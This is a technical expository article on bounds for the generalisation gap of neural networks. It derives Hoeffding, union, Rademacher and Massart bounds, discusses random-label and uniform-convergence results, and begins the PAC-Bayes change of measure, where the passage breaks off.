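# Topological and PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds over random sets of trained parameters, compared with Rademacher bounds

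## The generalisation gap and the parameters a training run visits

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the first general theory of such bounds around 1970. They bounded the largest gap over all the models that a learning method could return. Neural networks often have far more adjustable parameters than training examples, and for them this largest gap is too big to explain how well they work.

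A line of research that began in 2020 with a paper by Umut Şimşekli and colleagues considers a much smaller collection, the parameter values that one training run passes through. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) follows this work through fractal geometry, topology and algorithmic stability. Most of the resulting bounds combine a measure of the collection's shape with a measure of how strongly it depends on the training data. It is less obvious how they relate to the older Rademacher bounds, which depend on how well a set of models can fit random noise, and whether the newer bounds are ever small enough to be useful for a real network.

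### Risks and gaps

Write a data point as $z=(x,y)$, an input with its label. Data points come from an unknown probability distribution $\mu$. The training set $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ contains $n$ points that come from $\mu$ independently of one another, which statisticians call an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) sample. A vector $w\in\mathbb{R}^d$ holds the model's parameters, which for a neural network means all its weights. The loss $\ell(w,z)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ does on $z$, and it lies between 0 and some constant $B$. Averaging the loss over the distribution gives the population risk, and averaging it over the training set gives the empirical risk:

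$$\mathcal{R}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}[\ell(w,z)],\qquad \widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,z_i).$$

The generalisation gap at $w$ is the difference $G_S(w)=\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)$.

A spam filter, for example, might describe each email by a few numbers, such as its count of links, and flag the email when a weighted sum of those numbers is at least zero. The weights form $w$. The natural loss is the 0–1 loss, equal to 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so $B=1$. If the filter misclassifies 30 of 1,000 training emails and would misclassify 8% of all future ones, its empirical risk is 0.03, its population risk is 0.08 and its gap is 0.05. In practice, we can't compute the population risk because we don't know $\mu$, but we can get an upper bound on it by adding a bound on the gap to the empirical risk.

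### Parameters fixed before the data arrive

The easy case is a vector $w$ that someone picks before seeing any data. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives the whole argument in a few lines. The losses $\ell(w,z_1),\dots,\ell(w,z_n)$ are then independent numbers in $[0,B]$ with mean $\mathcal{R}(w)$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from that mean. For every $t>0$,

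$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{tn(\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w))}\right]\le e^{nt^2B^2/8}.$$

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applied to the exponential above, at the level $e^{nts}$, it gives

$$\mathbb{P}_S\big(G_S(w)>s\big)\le e^{nt^2B^2/8-nts}.$$

The choice $t=4s/B^2$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2ns^2/B^2}$. Setting this equal to $\zeta$ and solving for $s$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

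$$G_S(w)\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

The gap is therefore of order $B/\sqrt n$. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) describes the confidence parameter, here $\zeta$, as the probability that the bound fails because of an "unusual" training set. With 1,000 emails and $\zeta=0.05$, the bound is 3.9 percentage points. For a filter chosen beforehand, the probability that the gap exceeds 5 points is less than 0.7%.

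Now suppose the person writes down $M$ vectors in advance. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances; this is the union bound. Some vector on the list therefore has a gap above $s$ with probability at most $Me^{-2ns^2/B^2}$, and with probability at least $1-\zeta$ every vector on the list satisfies

$$G_S(w)\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log M+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

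The guarantee depends on the list's length only through its logarithm. With 1,000 emails, going from one filter to a million loosens the guarantee from 3.9 to 9.2 percentage points. Since the inequality holds for all the filters at once, it holds for whichever one makes the fewest training errors. Alquier attributes the $\log M$ term to having to learn which of the $M$ predictors is best, and the term is tolerable only while $M$ stays well below $e^n$.

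An infinite set $\mathcal{W}$ needs one more step, which Leroux and colleagues sketch. Suppose that moving from $w$ to $w'$ changes the loss by at most $L\|w-w'\|$, in other words that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz. The covering number $N_\delta(\mathcal{W})$ is the fewest balls of radius $\delta$ that together cover $\mathcal{W}$. Every $w$ in the set lies within $\delta$ of some ball's centre, and replacing $w$ by that centre changes each of the two risks by at most $L\delta$. A union bound over the centres then gives, for all $w\in\mathcal{W}$ at once,

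$$G_S(w)\le 2L\delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\log N_\delta(\mathcal{W})+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

For a ball in $\mathbb{R}^d$, $\log N_\delta$ grows in proportion to $d$, so the argument gives no useful bound for large networks. Finite precision does not fix this. With 32 bits per weight there are at most $2^{32d}$ weight vectors, a finite list with $\log M\approx 22d$. For a million weights and 50,000 training examples, the union bound is about 15, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

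### Parameters that the data choose

Training does not choose $w$ from a short list fixed in advance. Once $w$ depends on $S$, the Hoeffding step fails because the optimiser has adjusted $w$ to make $\ell(w,z_i)$ small, so the training losses no longer have mean $\mathcal{R}(w)$.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a parameter vector fixed before the data are drawn, but it can fail badly for a vector trained on those data, as random labels show. If every label is a fair coin flip, every classifier errs on half of all future data. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, recall earlier findings that neural networks can still fit such labels. A network that fits all of them has an empirical risk of 0 and a gap of 0.5. For a vector fixed in advance and 50,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the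 probability of so large a gap by $e^{-25{,}000}$.

The union bound does not apply to a list of the vectors a run visited, because that list depends on the training data. A run of 5,000 steps visits about 5,000 vectors, and with 50,000 examples the formula would give a gap of 1.1 points. But the final vector of the random-label network is on the list from its own run and has a gap of 50 points.

The classical remedy is to prove a bound that holds for all classifiers in a predefined set at once, so that it also covers the one that training returns. LORIA's *Uniform error bounds for finite function classes* explains this approach in plain terms. The set must contain every classifier that training might return on any sample, and for a neural network this gives the bound of 15 again.

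### Random sets

Both the classical remedy and the newer work bound the worst-case gap over a set $\mathcal{W}$,

$$G_S(\mathcal{W})=\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\big(\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)\big),$$

where the supremum is simply the maximum if $\mathcal{W}$ is finite. The difference is that the newer work lets the set depend on the data. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, treat a training algorithm as a map from $(S,U)$ to a closed set $\mathcal{W}_{S,U}\subset\mathbb{R}^d$. Here $U$ stands for the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it draws training examples. The output is a random set.

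Four cases are worth keeping in mind. If the set contains only the final vector, the worst-case gap is the ordinary gap of the trained model. If the map ignores $S$ and $U$ and always returns the same set, the problem is the classical one, and Rademacher complexity is the standard tool for it. The case that matters most in practice is the trajectory $\{w_k: K_1\le k\le K_2\}$ of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly moves the weights a small step downhill on the loss of a random batch of examples, or of Adam, a popular variant that adapts its step sizes. The last case is a continuous path $\{W_t: 0\le t\le T\}$ that solves a stochastic differential equation such as

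$$dW_t=-\nabla\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(W_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dB_t,$$

in which the weights slide down the empirical risk while a Brownian motion $B_t$ (unrelated to the constant $B$) shakes them. A path like this usually contains infinitely many vectors, so counting them is no help and one has to measure the set's geometry.

*Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis et al., 2024) defines the trajectory as the set of parameters visited from an iteration $t_0$, where training has come close to a local minimum of the empirical risk, to the last iteration $T$. The set has no order, so a run that visited the same points in reverse would have the same trajectory.

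### Why bound a whole trajectory?

People usually want a guarantee for the one model they will use, but Dupuis and colleagues give two reasons for bounding the gap over the whole trajectory.

One reason to bound the worst-case gap is that practitioners stop training when the loss flattens, or keep the checkpoint that looks best. A bound for iteration 5,000 does not cover a checkpoint selected by looking at the data. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the same point about bounds for any step fixed in advance. A bound on the worst-case gap over the set of parameters visited in training covers every stopping rule that picks an iterate from that set.

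This reason is not very strong on its own. If a high-probability bound holds for each fixed iteration, a union bound with confidence parameter $\zeta/T$ at each iteration covers all $T$ of them and adds a $\log T$ term. For 5,000 steps, $\log T$ is about 8.5, which is small beside the other terms in most bounds. *Anytime PAC-Bayes* calls this kind of solution valid but conservative, and objects that it gives no guarantee over an unlimited horizon. The union bound also does not work for a continuous path, which has infinitely many times.

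The other reason is that the iterates around a minimum carry information about it that a single vector does not, because they reflect the optimiser, its settings and the data together. With the large learning rates common in practice, training can also become chaotic and need not settle at a point. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) models SGD as converging to a random attractor, a set that the dynamics map onto itself as fresh noise arrives. It argues that generalisation in this regime depends on the geometry of the attractor rather than on any one solution in it. If this is right, a bound for the last iterate describes an arbitrary point on the attractor.

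The worst-case gap over a trajectory is at least as large as the gap of the model in use, and may be much larger. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024) notes that a bound over a fixed class cannot be good if the class contains one bad model. A trajectory contains far fewer models than the full parameter space, but one iterate with a large gap still raises the worst case for the whole trajectory. Tuci and colleagues (2025) measure the worst-case gap in experiments by recording the test risk minus the training risk at every iteration and reporting the maximum. Earlier experiments used the final gap or the worst test risk, neither of which is the quantity that the theorems bound.

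### The common template

Almost all of these bounds have the same form, which Leroux and colleagues use to organise their survey. In words, the worst-case gap is at most about the square root of complexity plus dependence plus a confidence term, divided by the number of training examples. In symbols, with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

$$G_S(\mathcal{W}_S)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{W}_S)+I(S,\mathcal{W}_S)+\log(1/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

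The sign $\lesssim$ omits smaller terms and constants, including $B$. $\mathcal{W}_S$ is the random set, with the algorithm's randomness left out of the notation. $C(\mathcal{W}_S)$ is the complexity term, which measures the size or geometry of the set; the simplest choice is the logarithm of a covering number. $I(S,\mathcal{W}_S)$ is the dependence term, typically a KL divergence or a mutual information, which compares the set's distribution given $S$ with one that does not depend on $S$. Because $n is under the square root, halving the bound requires four times as much data if the numerator does not change.

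The earlier results fit this form. A single vector fixed in advance has $C=I=0$, which leaves Hoeffding's bound. A fixed list of $M$ vectors has $C=\log M$ and $I=0$. If the set contains only the trained model, $C=0$ and only the $I$ term remains.

The 5,000 iterates of the random-label network have a log covering number of at most $\log 5{,}000\approx 8.5$ at any radius. The right-hand side of the bound must still reach 0.5 with $n=50{,}000$, so the dependence term $I$ must be in the thousands. When covering numbers are the complexity term, the geometry of a finite run therefore cannot explain memorisation, and a bound without $I$ would be false.

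### Vacuous, non-vacuous, tight, correlated

A valid bound can still be vacuous, meaning no better than what one knows without it. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (2022) gives the example of bounding a classification error by the constant 2, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the hypothetical example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of handwritten digits. The obvious threshold for an error rate is 100%. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) set a stricter threshold, the error rate of guessing labels at random. This is 50% for two equally likely classes and 90% for ten.

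A tight bound must also lie close to the true value. In one 2025 experiment by Tuci and colleagues, a graph neural network that classifies digits had a measured worst-case gap of 4.6 points and an estimated bound of 47.8 points. The bound is below 100%, but it is about ten times the measured gap.

A complexity measure can correlate with the generalisation gap without giving a useful bound. Andreeva and colleagues train many networks with different settings and check whether their complexity measures rank the runs in the same order as the gaps. Multiplying a measure by a thousand would leave that ranking unchanged but make any bound built on it useless. A constant bound of 30% would be non-vacuous but could not rank the runs. Strong correlations are evidence that the shape of a trajectory is related to generalisation, but they do not show how large the bound is, particularly as they leave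 out the dependence term.

A held-out set is an easier way to certify a single trained network. The trained vector is fixed relative to fresh data, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, and 10,000 held-out examples bound the difference between the held-out error and the population risk at 1.2 points with 95% confidence. Gastpar and colleagues accept this but regard it as a measurement after the fact that does little to explain why an algorithm generalises. To be useful, a bound computed from the training run has to explain or predict generalisation, which the held-out set only measures.

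## Rademacher bounds over a fixed set of parameters

The union bound counts parameter vectors, so two spam filters that treat every training email alike still count as two. Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measurement on the training sample. Flip a fair coin for each training point to get signs $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and search the set for the vector whose losses line up best with those signs. The average score over all coin flips is the empirical Rademacher complexity:

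$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\frac{\epsilon_1\ell(w,z_1)+\dots+\epsilon_n\ell(w,z_n)}{n}\right].$$

The score is high only if some vector in the set has large losses where the sign is $+1$ and small losses where it is $-1$. A single vector scores zero on average, because its losses do not depend on the signs. Adding vectors to the set can raise the score but cannot lower it.

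Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved risk bounds in terms of this quantity. Their definition has an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value around the sum; the version above is the one that Dupuis and colleagues use. If $\mathcal{W}$ does not depend on $S$, then with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

$$G_S(\mathcal{W})\le 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

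### Proof of the bound

Let $S'=(z_1',\dots,z_n')$ be a second sample from $\mu$, independent of $S$. It is called a ghost sample because nobody ever collects it. The population risk of $w$ is the average of $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_{S'}(w)$ over ghost samples, and the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so

$$\mathbb{E}_S[G_S(\mathcal{W})]\le\mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\left[\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell(w,z_i')-\ell(w,z_i)\big)\right].$$

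Now swap $z_i$ with $z_i'$ for some of the indices. All $2n$ points are independent draws from $\mu$, so the two samples have the same joint distribution after the swap as before it. The set $\mathcal{W}$ also stays the same, since it does not depend on the data. The only effect is to reverse the sign of the $i$-th difference. The expectation therefore has the same value for every choice of signs, and we can average over random ones:

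$$\mathbb{E}_S[G_S(\mathcal{W})]\le\mathbb{E}_{S,S',\epsilon}\left[\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\big(\ell(w,z_i')-\ell(w,z_i)\big)\right]\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})].$$

The last step splits the supremum into one for $S'$ and one for $S$. Each contributes the same amount, because $-\epsilon_i$ has the same distribution as $\epsilon_i$.

This bounds the average over training sets, and McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound that holds with high probability for a single training set. If replacing any single $z_i$ changes a function $f(S)$ by at most $c$, then $f(S)$ exceeds its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/(nc^2)}$. We apply this to $f(S)=G_S(\mathcal{W})-2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})$, whose mean is at most zero. Replacing one training point changes the worst-case gap and the Rademacher complexity by at most $B/n$ each, so $c=3B/n$.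 Setting the probability bound equal to $\zeta$ and solving for $t$ gives the last term of the bound.

### Massart's lemma

For a finite set of $M$ vectors, Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher complexity explicitly. Write $a(w)=(\ell(w,z_1),\dots,\ell(w,z_n))$ for the losses of $w$ on the sample, and let $r$ be the largest Euclidean length of any $a(w)$. For every $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality lets us move the exponential inside the expectation, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term:

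$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\max_w\sum_i\epsilon_ia_i(w)}\le\sum_{w}\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\epsilon_ia_i(w)}\le M e^{\lambda^2r^2/2}.$$

The second inequality holds because $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\epsilon_ia_i}=\cosh(\lambda a_i)\le e^{\lambda^2a_i^2/2}$. Taking logarithms, dividing by $\lambda$ and choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log M}/r$ gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\le\frac{r\sqrt{2\log M}}{n}.$$

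Subtracting the same vector from every $a(w)$ leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, because the random signs have mean zero. So we can choose any centre and let $r$ be the largest distance from it to a loss vector. With losses between 0 and $B$, the centre $(B/2,\dots,B/2)$ gives $r\le B\sqrt n/2$ and hence $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\le B\sqrt{2\log M/n}$.

For a million filters and 1,000 emails this is 16.6 percentage points, worse than the union bound's 9.2 even before adding the confidence term. The Rademacher bound has the advantage when the filters resemble one another. If each of the million disagrees with some reference filter on at most 10 of the training emails, then $r\le\sqrt{10}$ and the term drops to 3.3 points, while the union bound stays at 9.2. The Rademacher bound also applies to infinite sets, because under the 0–1 loss $M$ need only count the distinct patterns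 of errors on the sample.

Bartlett and Mendelson also showed that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough to estimate the complexity accurately. However, the estimate requires finding the best vector, which is hard for most classes of interest. For a neural network, this amounts to training on random labels.

### Networks that fit random labels

If a set $\mathcal{W}$ of classifiers can fit every labelling of the $n$ training inputs, then for any draw of the signs it contains a classifier that errs exactly where the sign is $+1$. Under the 0–1 loss, that classifier's score is the number of plus signs divided by $n$, which averages $1/2$. So $\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})=1/2$, and the bound is vacuous because $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})=1$.

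Real networks come close to this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing its labels with random ones. They kept the learning-rate schedule and all other settings the same. The table gives their results without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

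| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.4 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.7 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

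The same Inception network thus has a gap of 14 points on the true labels and 90 on random ones. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The network also fitted the training data perfectly when the images were replaced with pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

These experiments use only a few labellings, but Rademacher complexity is an average over random labellings, so a network that fits nearly all of them has a complexity near the maximum. Zhang and colleagues give a value near 1 because they apply the definition to predictions of $\pm1$ instead of losses of 0 or 1. They also prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ coordinates, so about 103,000 weights are enough for 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each.

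Explicit regularisation does not make the bound informative. With regularisation, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them on CIFAR-10. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiments also count against the idea that SGD in effect searches a much simpler class than the architecture allows. A simple class would have a small generalisation gap, so its training error on random labels would have to be high, but the observed training error was nearly zero. Whether SGD stays within a simple class when the labels are real remains open.

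### A bound that depends on the size of the weights

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky pursued that possibility by measuring the weights of the trained network. Their paper, *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), uses two quantities. The margin of a training point is the network's output for the correct class minus its largest output for any other class. The spectral norm $\|A\|_\sigma$ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For a network with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers by zero) and weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$, the spectral complexity is

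$$R_A=\left(\prod_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_\sigma\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\left(\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The $M_i$ are reference matrices fixed in advance, such as zero, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the rows of $A_i-M_i$. With high probability, for every network and every margin $\gamma>0$ at once, the error rate is at most the fraction of training points with margin $\gamma$ or less, plus a term that is roughly

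$$\frac{R_A}{\gamma\sqrt n}\times(\text{typical length of an input}),$$

up to constants and logarithms, and the usual confidence term. The proof covers the outputs that each layer can produce on the training inputs, combines the covers layer by layer, and converts the result into a Rademacher complexity through a sequence of finer and finer covers, with Massart's lemma at each step.

In experiments with AlexNet, the product of spectral norms was larger for random labels than for true ones, and it tracked the generalisation gap during training. The margins, divided by the spectral complexity, were also smaller for random labels. The bound therefore varies with the difficulty of the task, unlike a parameter count.

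The bound can be vacuous in practice. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units, weights that look like independent Gaussian numbers, and zero reference matrices, the second factor of $R_A$ is about 5,700. Dividing by $\sqrt{60{,}000}$, for the 60,000 training images of the digit dataset MNIST, gives about 23. The margin cannot exceed $\sqrt2$ times the product of spectral norms times the input length, so the whole term is at least 16, above the maximum error rate of 1. Using the initial weights as references makes the distances smaller but does not solve the problem.

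In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained a five-layer network of this width on different amounts of MNIST data, one example per step, until 99% of the training points had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the bound grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, so ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and made the bound about five times larger. The bound grew because the product of spectral norms increased roughly in proportion to $n$, which more than cancelled the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. The bound behaved better with larger batches, so this growth does not occur in all training settings.

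### What Nagarajan and Kolter proved

One can also look for a smaller set than any norm can describe, and Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest set that could work. They take a collection $\mathcal{S}_\zeta$ of training sets that has probability at least $1-\zeta$, and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on members of $\mathcal{S}_\zeta$. The resulting set of classifiers depends on the data distribution and the algorithm but not on the sample. They then take the largest absolute difference $|\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)|$ over all these classifiers and all $S\in\mathcal{S}_\zeta$, and choose $\mathcal{S}_\zeta$ to make it as small as possible.

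Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $\|u\|=1/\sqrt n$, and $D$ noise coordinates $x_2$, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance $32/D$. Training from zero with gradient steps of size 1 produces signal weights $2nu$ and noise weights $\sum_i y_ix_2^{(i)}$. The classifier's output times the correct label is positive when the classifier is right. On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4 to this product and the noise almost nothing, provided $D$ is much larger than $n$. On a training input, the noise weights include that input's own noise, which adds about 32, for a total of about 36.

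Reversing the noise in every training input changes the total to $4-32=-28$, so the classifier misclassifies every example in the altered dataset. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the altered dataset has the same distribution as the original. Removing a fraction $\zeta\le1/4$ of the training sets therefore leaves some pairs of original and altered datasets intact. By the theorem, when $D$ exceeds $n$ by a sufficiently large logarithmic factor, the learned classifier has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, while even the smallest set has a uniform bound of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

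Every classifier in this set can have a population risk below $\varepsilon$, and the worst-case gap used here, population risk minus empirical risk, is then also below $\varepsilon$. The failure is in the opposite direction, with empirical risk far above population risk, and Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result does not cover purely one-sided bounds. But exchanging $S$ and $S'$ in the proof above shows that $2\,\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})]$ also bounds the average worst excess of empirical over population risk, which is close to 1 here for small $\zeta$ and $\varepsilon$. The Rademacher bound on this set is therefore nearly vacuous, even though the gap it bounds is below $\varepsilon$.

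They give two further examples. One is an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and frozen hidden weights, for which they derive the learned function exactly. The other, which is partly empirical, is a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that learns to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error falls as $n^{-0.5}$, but when each training point is projected onto the other sphere and relabelled to match, the network misclassifies all of them. For deep networks on real data, they only conjecture that SGD finds a boundary that is simple overall and has many microscopic irregularities near the training points. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats the caveat that uniform bounds may still work when training includes explicit regularisation.

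Later summaries often claim more than this. Leroux and colleagues write that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise noise. This is false as stated, because a set containing one network trained on other data is fixed, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a good bound for it. Memorisation of noisy labels is not the cause either, since the labels in the linear example are noiseless and the classifiers in the reduced set all predict well. Dupuis and colleagues say more carefully that such bounds "may be vacuous", and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) correctly describes the results as constructed examples.

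### Replies

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the failure and prove a similar one for linear regression with more features than examples. They instead apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor close to the learned one. The learned predictor's gap is then the sum of the surrogate's gap and two differences between the predictors, one in population risk and one in empirical risk. In the regression example, the surrogate is fitted to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Nobody can observe the noise separately in practice, but a proof can still use this surrogate. Uniform convergence accounts for the surrogate's gap, because the surrogates belong to a set over which the gaps vanish as $n$ grows, and separate arguments control the other two terms.

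*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) studies a linear regression problem and compares uniform bounds for the same learned predictor over two different sets. A bound over all predictors of limited norm cannot show any learning, but a bound over only the low-norm predictors that fit the training data perfectly proves that the risk converges to the best possible value. The second set is data-dependent, because the sample determines which predictors fit perfectly.

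*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) responds only to the two-spheres example. It analyses infinitely wide ReLU networks and shows that moving an input from radius $r$ to radius $\tilde r$ along the same ray multiplies the output by $\tilde r/r$ and adds a term controlled by the bias of the output layer. Without that bias, the output keeps its sign, so a network that classifies a training point correctly must misclassify its projection onto the other sphere. A large enough bias or training set removes the effect. This weakens the example as evidence about networks in general, but does not affect the linear theorem.

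### When the set depends on the data

Swapping $z_i$ with $z_i'$ in the proof of the Rademacher bound is valid because $\mathcal{W}$ is independent of $S$. If the set is a training trajectory $\mathcal{W}_S$, the swap also changes the set, because the algorithm now trains on $z_i'$. Reversing the sign of the $i$-th difference while keeping the old set therefore no longer gives the same expectation. The McDiarmid step also fails, since one new training point can move the whole trajectory and change the worst-case gap by much more than $B/n$.

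An extreme learner shows how much goes wrong. It stores the training set in its parameters, returns the stored label for any input it has seen and answers "spam" for everything else. Suppose that inputs never repeat and that every label is a fair coin flip. The output set is the single vector $w_S$, so

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\{w_S\})=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_i\,\ell(w_S,z_i)\right]=0.$$

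With 50,000 examples and $\zeta=0.05$, the Rademacher formula would bound the gap at 1.6 percentage points. The actual gap is 50 points, because the learner makes no training errors but errs on half of all new inputs.

The classical remedy is to use a fixed set large enough for every possible sample. This makes the theorem valid again, but Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) warn in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* that such a set can be very rich. For the memorising learner, it contains a classifier for every labelling, so its complexity is $1/2$ and the bound is vacuous again.

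Foster and colleagues instead redefine the complexity so that the parameter set changes along with the swapped points. They take two samples $S$ and $T$, train on $S$ after replacing its $i$-th point with the $i$-th point of $T$ wherever $\epsilon_i=-1$, and correlate the signs with the losses on $T$. For the memorising learner, the points of $T$ with a minus sign are in the training set and have loss 0, while those with a plus sign are new and have an average loss of $1/2$. Half the signs are plus, so the modified complexity is $1/4$, and twice that is exactly the gap of $1/2$. However, computing this complexity requires retraining on many mixed samples, and turning it into a high-probability bound requires a further assumption about how stable the sets are.

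The ordinary complexity of $\mathcal{W}_S$ can be computed from the one run, but it is not enough by itself. A learner that always returns the same vector, whatever the data, also produces a set with one point. If that vector encodes the true rule of a noiseless problem, its training losses are all zero, like the memoriser's, and its gap is zero. Any bound computed only from the shape of the set and its training losses gives both learners the same value. That value must be at least $1/2$ to be valid for the memoriser, so it is also at least $1/2$ for the learner whose gap is zero. A useful bound therefore has to include something about how the set depends on the data.

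## PAC-Bayes bounds for single parameters and for random sets

PAC-Bayes bounds measure this dependence with a term that compares the distribution from which a learner draws its parameters with a distribution fixed before seeing the data. David McAllester proved the first of these bounds in the late 1990s, inspired by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson's analysis of a Bayesian-style estimator. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's phrase for a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error. The theory originally dealt with single parameter vectors, and a 2024 extension to whole trajectories uses the same short proof.

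### From a list of vectors to a distribution

The union bound over a list of $M$ vectors gives each vector an equal share, $\zeta/M$, of the allowed failure probability. Unequal shares work just as well. Suppose someone assigns a probability $P(w)$ to each vector before seeing the data and applies Hoeffding's inequality to $w$ with failure probability $\zeta P(w)$. The shares still add up to $\zeta$, so with probability at least $1-\zeta$ every vector on the list satisfies

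$$G_S(w)\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(w)}+\log\frac1\zeta}{2n}}.$$

For example, a favourite spam filter might get probability 1/2 while a million others share the rest equally. With 1,000 emails and $\zeta=0.05$, the bound is 4.3 percentage points for the favourite and 9.4 for each of the others. When all filters had equal probability, it was about 9.2 for each.

A continuous distribution such as a Gaussian gives every vector probability zero, which makes this bound infinite. PAC-Bayes theory therefore lets the learner return a distribution $Q_S$ over parameter vectors and bounds the average gap over vectors drawn from it. $P$, which is fixed before the data arrive, is called the prior, and $Q_S$ is called the posterior. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* that the posterior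 need not come from Bayes' rule and that the learning algorithm need not use the prior. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is loose.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes over the role of $\log\frac{1}{P(w)}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}(w)\right].$$

Here $dQ/dP$ is the ratio of the densities. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are equal, and infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to a region where $P$ gives none. If $Q$ puts all its mass on one vector $w$ from a list, the divergence is $\log\frac{1}{P(w)}$.

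### The change of measure

Let $\phi(w,S)$ be any function of the parameter vector and the training set, for example a multiple of the gap. For every distribution $Q$ with a density relative to $P$,

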